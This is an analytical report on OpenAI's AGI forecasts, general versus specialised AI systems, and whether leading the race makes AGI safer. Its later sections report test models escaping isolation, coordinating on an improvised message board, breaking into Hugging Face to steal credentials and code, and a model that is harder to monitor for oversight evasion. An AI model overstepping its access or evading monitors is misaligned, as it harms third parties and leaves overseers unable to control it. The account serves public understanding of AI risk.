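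Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. After a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects equal steps will predict a later rise from 10% to 12%, but the same rate of progress may take it to 20%.

Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though Todd suggests correcting for their optimism by assuming that whatever they say will happen in six months will take 6 to 18 months. They have an advantage over other forecasters because they see models before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones. The questions also favoured them, since most were about mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has done best. On GDP and jobs, the people who expected little change were right.

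### Was the reasoning sound?

Most of the forecasts from 2018 cannot be settled yet. Tim Persons, who told Congress that AGI was unlikely "for decades if at all", could yet be right. *Thoughts on short timelines* gave AGI at most a 1–2% chance within ten years, a period that ends in 2028. But anyone who held that view should have raised their estimate substantially. Suppose a person started at 2% and considers the progress since then 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to (0.02 × 20) ÷ (0.02 × 20 + 0.98), or about 29%. With a factor of 5, it rises to only 9%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and the weak results on open-ended work are a reason to keep it low. Either figure makes AGI a serious possibility, which is all that Sutskever claimed.

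OpenAI was partly right, but for reasons other than the ones it gave. Compute grew much more slowly than the trend OpenAI had published, and a new way of training made up the difference. Its inference that barriers would keep falling because they had fallen before is also unreliable. Herbert Simon reasoned in much the same way from the successes of 1957 and was wrong by decades. Sutskever's point that the method is general has held up much better. In 2018, the idea that one learning method would lead to one system for many tasks was a guess, and most researchers did not plan around it.

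OpenAI also produced much of the evidence itself. It made GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI spent billions of dollars to make its own forecast come true. Its success shows that it understood what its methods could do, but not how soon anyone would have got this far if OpenAI had never tried.

Being right about the speed of progress does not make it right to build AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now takes fast progress as a reason for caution. On the same September weekend that OpenAI published its first figures on automated research, he called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

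## Whether general or specialised systems achieve more

General-purpose models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, but the same money and talent might have achieved more if applied to separate problems. This cannot be tested directly, so the best evidence comes from tasks that both general and specialised systems have attempted, and from a few where only specialised systems do well.

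### AlphaFold and the hurricane model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020) describes CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 to test programs that predict these shapes. Teams make their predictions without seeing the measured shapes, which experimenters have only just determined or are still working out.

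CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentages of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% would score 89.5. Biologists consider a score of about 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

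DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 contest. On the hardest proteins its median was 87.0, according to Google DeepMind (2020). In the assessors' overall ranking, AlphaFold got 244 points and the next best team got 91. DeepMind's staff intervened by hand in some predictions but later matched those results without intervening.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures, and it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network uses these clues to predict the protein's coordinates and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times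 as many as experimenters had measured in half a century. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

Predicting protein structures suits a specialised system unusually well, because biologists had a precise question, decades of public data and an independent contest long before DeepMind began working on it.

Hurricane forecasting has the same advantages. Traditional programs calculate the movement of air and heat from the laws of physics, whereas DeepMind's model uses patterns in historical records. Google's engineers built it with scientists from Colorado State University and the National Hurricane Center, the American agency that issues official forecasts (Michigan Public, 2025). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks the model first and the official forecast second at predicting the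 paths of Atlantic storms in 2025.

In September 2026, Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than the official forecasts'. A 30% reduction would cut an error of 200 nautical miles to 140.

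DeepMind's hurricane model did less well on other measures. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their usual errors beat both. Its predictions were also less steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer the steadier forecast.

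AlphaFold and the hurricane model were tested against other specialised systems, because no language model could do either task nearly as well. They show that focused work can bring large benefits without AGI. Comparing general and specialised systems directly requires a task on which both have been tested.

### Three years of the mathematics olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six new problems, each worth seven points. DeepMind attempted the 2024 problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof combines a language model with the reinforcement learning method DeepMind had used to master chess and Go. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

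People had written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind had to make its own training material. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and learned from every proof that Lean verified. At the olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. But people had translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

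A year later, general-purpose models reached the gold-medal standard. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Luong and Lockhart report that Gemini solved five problems in ordinary language within the time limit. DeepMind had given this version extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. This made it less general, but according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, a DeepMind researcher said that a version without olympiad problems or hints got the same score. OpenAI's general reasoning model also solved five problems.

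The two years had different problems, so a fairer comparison is with specialised provers on the 2025 exam. ByteDance Seed (2025) entered one that scored 30 points after three days and finished a fifth problem after four more.

| Year | System | Kind | Points out of 42 | Gold from | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 | 29 | Problems translated by hand; up to three days |
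| 2025 | Seed Prover | Specialised | 30 | 35 | Problems translated by hand; three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training | 35 | 35 | Ordinary language; normal time limit |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General | 42 | 29 | Ordinary language; no tools |

The 2025 result was weaker evidence than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the general models solved, and 50 to the one they failed. No problem fell between 25 and 50, so the general models had no chance to show whether they could match AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The startup Harmonic also produced formal proofs of the five problems with a specialised system. The olympiad's officials checked only the answers, not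 how much computing each company had used.

By 2026 the maths exam was too easy to distinguish general systems from specialised ones. Anthropic had its general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each of the six problems. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that an investor tried the problems on four systems, and all four scored a perfect 42. One of them came from the startup Axiom Math, which makes a specialised prover.

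General models started behind the provers but caught up within two years, and they could still write code or summarise a contract. The two kinds were never fully separate, since DeepMind had built its provers partly from Gemini. Specialised provers keep one clear advantage in that a computer can check their work, whereas a long proof in ordinary language may contain a mistake that takes an expert weeks to find. By May 2026 five journals had accepted papers based on proofs from Axiom's system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

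### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, a company that sells financial data, tried to combine the benefits of general and specialised systems in one language model. *BloombergGPT* (2023), by Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, describes training it on 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and almost as much general text. The training run used 512 graphics chips for about 53 days. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a cheaper alternative, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at about $2.67 million.

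BloombergGPT easily beat three general-purpose models on financial tasks, including one with more than three times as many parameters and over twice the training compute. Wu and colleagues, who built BloombergGPT, concluded from earlier specialised models that general models could not replace specialised ones. But they did not test GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month their paper appeared.

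In 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also far better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people and companies in loan agreements, but a small, old-fashioned program trained on such agreements had done much better than both.

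GPT-4 was much larger than BloombergGPT, so its better results do not by themselves show that general data beats specialised data, though they are often described that way. Training BloombergGPT took 2.4 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or some 85 times as much. Financial data gave BloombergGPT an advantage over general models trained with similar compute. GPT-4 overcame that advantage without any special effort by OpenAI to serve banks.

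Bloomberg could not easily have responded by scaling up. The scaling rules of the time recommended training on about 1.1 trillion tokens for its budget, but Bloomberg had about 700 billion, and any large addition would have been general text. OpenAI could also spread GPT-4's cost across customers in every industry, while Bloomberg had to recover its costs from finance alone.

### Why varied data can help with a single task

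A program that sorts financial news has to recognise "losses narrowed" as good news. Few financial headlines use that exact phrase, but any large body of English shows what "narrowed" means and that a smaller loss is better than a bigger one. General text therefore contains much of the information the financial task requires.

A small calculation shows when such borrowing pays. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate its patients' average recovery time after an operation, and individual times have a standard deviation σ of 10 days. If it uses its own *n* = 25 patients, the expected squared error is σ²/*n* = 4, a typical error of two days. It could instead use *N* = 2,500 patients from other clinics, whose true average differs from its own by *b* days. The expected squared error is then

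*b*² + σ²/*N*.

If *b* is 1, this is 1.04, so the typical error falls to about one day. If *b* is 3, it rises to about three days. If the clinic already has 400 patients of its own, its typical error is half a day, so the outside data is worse in both cases. Developers can do better than choosing one source by training a neural network on varied data first and then adjusting it with data from the task. But varied data helps most when the task's own data is scarce and the other data is similar to it.

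Text does not meet the second condition for many scientific problems. A model trained on every biology textbook can explain protein folding, but the books contain few of the coordinates that AlphaFold learned from. DeepMind did use varied data for its hurricane model, but that data suited the problem. By its own account, it trained the model on nearly 5,000 past storms and on reconstructions of the whole world's weather. Five thousand storms are not many, but data on ordinary weather can help because the same physics applies.

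A general model can also require too much computation. A network does roughly two operations per parameter for each word it processes. A spam filter with a million parameters might need two million operations per message, while a general model with a trillion parameters would need two trillion for every word. An email company that handles billions of messages a day would need the general model to be far better to justify using it.

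### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

People who favour scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then stalled, and methods based on large-scale search or learning overtook them.

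Sutton used "general methods" to mean ways of building systems, and the systems in all four examples were specialised. The hurricane model also fits the lesson, since it learns from data what forecasters used to calculate from equations. The essay therefore gives no reason to prefer one general-purpose model to a thousand specialised ones trained by the same method.

"The Bitter Lesson" does not endorse language models, which Sutton has since criticised for learning from what people wrote instead of from their own experience. The essay also says only that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. A company that needs a working product this year may do better with built-in knowledge, even if a larger network would overtake that product in ten years.

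The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that successful networks contain more human ingenuity than Sutton allowed. For instance, people designed the structure that lets image recognisers identify a cat anywhere in a picture. AlphaFold supports both men's views. Its designers built a lot of geometry into the 2020 version, and it won by a wide margin. In 2024 they removed much of that geometry from AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to DNA and drugs.

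### From one system per task to one model with tools

Language research has changed more than any other part of the field. Until about 2018, a laboratory that wanted to translate, answer questions and detect angry reviews usually built three systems with three sets of labelled examples. Google's BERT then showed that researchers could train one network on plain text and slightly adjust a copy for each task. BERT set records on eleven tasks. GPT-3, in 2020, made the copies unnecessary for many purposes. A user could describe a task in words, give a few examples and get a usable answer from the same model.

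General-purpose models came to do well even in translation, which had been a separate research field for decades, with its own contests. In the 2024 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation, human judges put one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the top group for 9 of 11 language pairs. Many researchers who had built task-specific systems began testing or adapting general models instead. Small specialised programs remained in use mainly where speed, price or privacy mattered more than a small gain in quality.

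General models have since begun to use other programs as tools. The developer describes each tool to the model in words. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. For example, a biologist could ask a general model how a mutation might affect a protein. The model could request a prediction from AlphaFold, check the reliability estimates, and explain the result, leaving out the parts that are probably wrong.

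Even simple tools can greatly improve a general model's results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on specialised charts, such as wind diagrams and survival curves from medical trials. It scored 29.6% from the images alone and 83.0% when it could crop and analyse them with ordinary software. In another test, it had to write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures. Tools raised the overlap between its part and the real one from 0.37 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. In both tests, the model was good at deciding what to measure but poor at measuring by eye.

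### Where each approach leads

Specialised research produces excellent answers to questions that are already precisely defined. So far it has done more than general-purpose models for protein science and storm warnings. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly cite AlphaFold as a success for specialisation. But AlphaFold came from a laboratory whose stated goal was general intelligence, and it used attention, a technique other researchers had developed for translation. A field with no interest in generality might have taken longer to produce it.

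General systems can give adequate answers to an enormous number of questions, including many that nobody would have built a specialised system to answer. If an insurance company had 500 kinds of office task, building a separate model for each at BloombergGPT's price would cost over $1.3 billion. Small specialised programs would be far cheaper, but someone would still have to collect and label data for all 500 tasks, and do it again whenever a form changed. Most paid office work consists of tasks like these, so generality is the better route to the kind of AGI that OpenAI's Charter describes.

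The choice between general and specialised systems may matter less if general models learn to build specialised ones. A model that can write code can already train a small network to sort a company's invoices. Inventing something like AlphaFold is much harder, and models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them for a new training method. For now, a university group with a few graphics chips and twenty years of whale recordings will probably achieve more by building a program that recognises whales than by trying to build a slightly better general model.

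## Whether building it first lets OpenAI make it safer

OpenAI thinks it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. It argues in its Charter that a laboratory must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. This is its main reason for building AGI rather than studying it or warning people about it.

The prospect of making AGI safer justifies OpenAI in building it first only if OpenAI's influence removes more danger than its participation adds. Suppose OpenAI's work brings AGI forward by three years, and researchers could have used each of those years to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. OpenAI's influence would then have to lower that chance by more than three points.

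Nobody knows these numbers, but some evidence could help estimate them. OpenAI's claim would be stronger if other laboratories copied safety methods that only a frontier laboratory could have developed, or if OpenAI gave up money or time for safety. The claim would be weaker if OpenAI dropped its safety promises when they became expensive, caused accidents itself, or drew more competitors into the race.

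### Methods that other laboratories copied

The best example of a method that spread is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to give each clip a score *s*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

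If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised getting high scores and learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for one. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have also used versions of it.

The robot experiment gives OpenAI's claim little support, because it needed little compute and DeepMind took part. The work on GPT-3 supports the claim better, since nobody could have shown that the method worked on a large language model without having one. But the same method made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success brought more money and competitors into the field. Laboratories had commercial reasons to copy the method, so its spread doesn't show that they would copy a safety method that reduced their sales.

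Other companies have also influenced OpenAI. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to its models' abilities. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later.

OpenAI began its practice of releasing AI in steps with GPT-2. It announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two young researchers had already published a copy, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had therefore delayed public access by only about six months, which shows how little a single developer can hold back once others know that something is possible.

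### Restraint in 2026

The foundation's safety committee has used its power to hold models back. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that few details are public.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Fried explains that a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new models the same week, so OpenAI could have lost customers by delaying. But the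 delay was short, as Astra came out less than a month after the first news of it.

OpenAI also had to improvise, because its framework contained no safeguards for models at a critical level. It had planned to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI rated Astra critical and restarted its largest training run without having added them to the framework.

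By September, OpenAI's leaders were asking the whole field to slow down. Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development that summer. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

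Pachocki also argues for continuing to build, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). This argument is more specific than the Charter's and may well be right, but it is slightly awkward because some of the rogue agents of 2026 were OpenAI's own.

A company's public calls for restraint mean little unless it also acts on them in private. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, responded that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. The warning also didn't immediately persuade the American government. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

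### The promise of a fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. This was less generous than it sounded because it excluded any compute OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's compute tripled within a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be under 7% of the new total.

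The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A later *New Yorker* investigation reported that the team had received far less compute than OpenAI had promised, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (2026).

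The Next Web lists two more closures: the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson says that the research leaders for each type of risk report to the head of safety.

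Closing a team doesn't prove that its work stopped, since other teams may have taken it over. The shortfall in compute is stronger evidence against OpenAI, because the company set the target itself and compute is easy to count. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing how much it spends on safety research each year.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The trouble began two months earlier, when models in training found an unauthorised way to reach the internet. By 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were communicating through an improvised message board.

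According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They were looking for information for a task they had been given, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

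OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly admitted this on 21 July. OpenAI normally has automated monitors read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on the tests involved.

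This accident is direct evidence against the idea that building AGI makes it safer. People who only studied AI or advised on it could not have caused the accident, and OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. But Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so another leading laboratory might have had a similar accident if OpenAI had never existed.

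OpenAI was fairly open after the breach. In August it published a technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI tightened the security of its tests, though it expected this to slow its research, and that two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Other laboratories and lawmakers can learn from an accident like this only if the company that caused it tells them what happened.

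### Harder to monitor

Six weeks after admitting the breach, OpenAI released Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, and OpenAI said Astra still seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, for example by also reading the activity inside the network.

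OpenAI can make AGI safer by leading only if it uses its lead to protect safeguards like this one. With Astra, it disclosed the problem and released the model anyway. Disclosing the problem was better than hiding it, but the release suggests that commercial pressure affected the decision, since a company without close rivals could have waited until its monitoring improved.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

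The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

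Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while trying to make the company safer. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would fill that role. So the dismissals did not end OpenAI's cooperation with METR, but they may still have discouraged employees from reporting problems.

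### Rivals founded by former staff

In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. OpenAI's founders and former leaders have since started at least four companies that compete with it. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab. In January 2026 it was worth $12 billion and some of its founding team were returning to OpenAI, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

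The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic worries some people involved. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

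OpenAI gave these founders experience of training very large models and a reputation that attracted investors. Some of them might have started laboratories without it, or done the same work at Google, but OpenAI probably made the race more crowded. It had said in its Charter that it feared this. Anthropic's safety policy is a partial defence of OpenAI, since the staff who left also took their concern about safety with them.

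### Has anyone triggered the stop-and-assist clause?

OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on its promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. It came closest in November 2023, in the few days after the board removed Altman. Sutskever later testified that the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned.

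Anthropic is still the obvious candidate. Its models beat OpenAI's on some tests, and Amodei wants laboratories to slow down. In August 2026 Altman expected OpenAI to have what he would call AGI by the end of the year. That forecast made it hard for him to deny that a rival only months behind had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which is the clause's typical trigger.

But the clause covers only a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI can argue that it is at least as close as Anthropic. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first. Coxon would also dispute that Anthropic is careful enough. So the condition has probably not been met, mainly because no careful laboratory has a clear lead.

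OpenAI's own directors would decide, at least at first. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter but does not mention the clause separately. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, which might have to decide whether OpenAI must follow the Charter as well as publish it.

Another part of the agreement could matter more. It requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. If giving way to a careful rival counts as a safety decision, they could not refuse on the grounds that it would cost investors money. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it thinks this rule covers.

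OpenAI has said so little about the clause that in September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to keep that promise. OpenAI could easily make the promise more credible by naming someone independent to judge when the condition is met.

### Musk's lawsuit

*Musk v. Altman* gave a court a chance to decide whether the mission binds OpenAI. Musk sued in 2024, arguing that his donations of roughly $40 million had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman breached it by turning OpenAI into a profit-seeking business. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit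 against OpenAI*.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations were not specific enough to create a trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also pointed to the non-profit's stake in the business, worth about $200 billion. In The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyer suggests another motive for the suit, saying that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding xAI.

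On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, the harm in the first of his three claims had to have occurred after 5 August 2021, but OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company in 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

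The court therefore did not decide whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI broke it. Musk's lawyer stressed this to the Daily Journal, and Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk sued in time is mainly a question of fact. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would also focus on timing. So even if Musk won the appeal, he might still need another trial to determine whether the mission binds the company.

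The testimony was more informative than the verdict. Kolter gave evidence about delayed models, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization" and described the corporation as the part that "ensures safety". Taylor's description is worrying because the non-profit's committee is supposed to check the corporation's decisions on safety. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

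For now, state attorneys general are best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025).

### What would have happened without OpenAI

OpenAI almost certainly caused some AI products to be released sooner. Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it kept from general release. It announced a public rival about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI sped up AGI, because Google could have kept building larger models in private.

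DeepMind had been aiming at AGI since 2010, so at least one laboratory would have been trying to build it even without OpenAI. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind might have taken more time over safety, but it might also have told the public less. Unlike Google, OpenAI has promised to stop and help a rival, and has given a charity the power to appoint its directors. These commitments count in OpenAI's favour only as far as they change what it does, and so far the evidence that they do is a few short delays.

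Some of the missing evidence probably exists in company records. Google's budgets from before and after ChatGPT's release would show whether Google had already planned to spend as much on large models as it later did. If it had, OpenAI changed the timing less than it seems. OpenAI's records would show how much compute its safety researchers received, how long each delay lasted and whether anyone overruled the safety staff. Its lobbying records would show whether it asked lawmakers for the same limits it called for in public.

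METR influences the leading laboratories without building frontier models. It investigated the Hugging Face breach, examined confidential evidence at Anthropic and now has assessors inside OpenAI. This counts against OpenAI's view that a laboratory has to be at the cutting edge to have much effect. But METR can do this work only because the companies give it access, and they control much of what it may see and publish. If governments gave outside testers a legal right of access, OpenAI would have a much weaker case that it must build AGI to make it safer.
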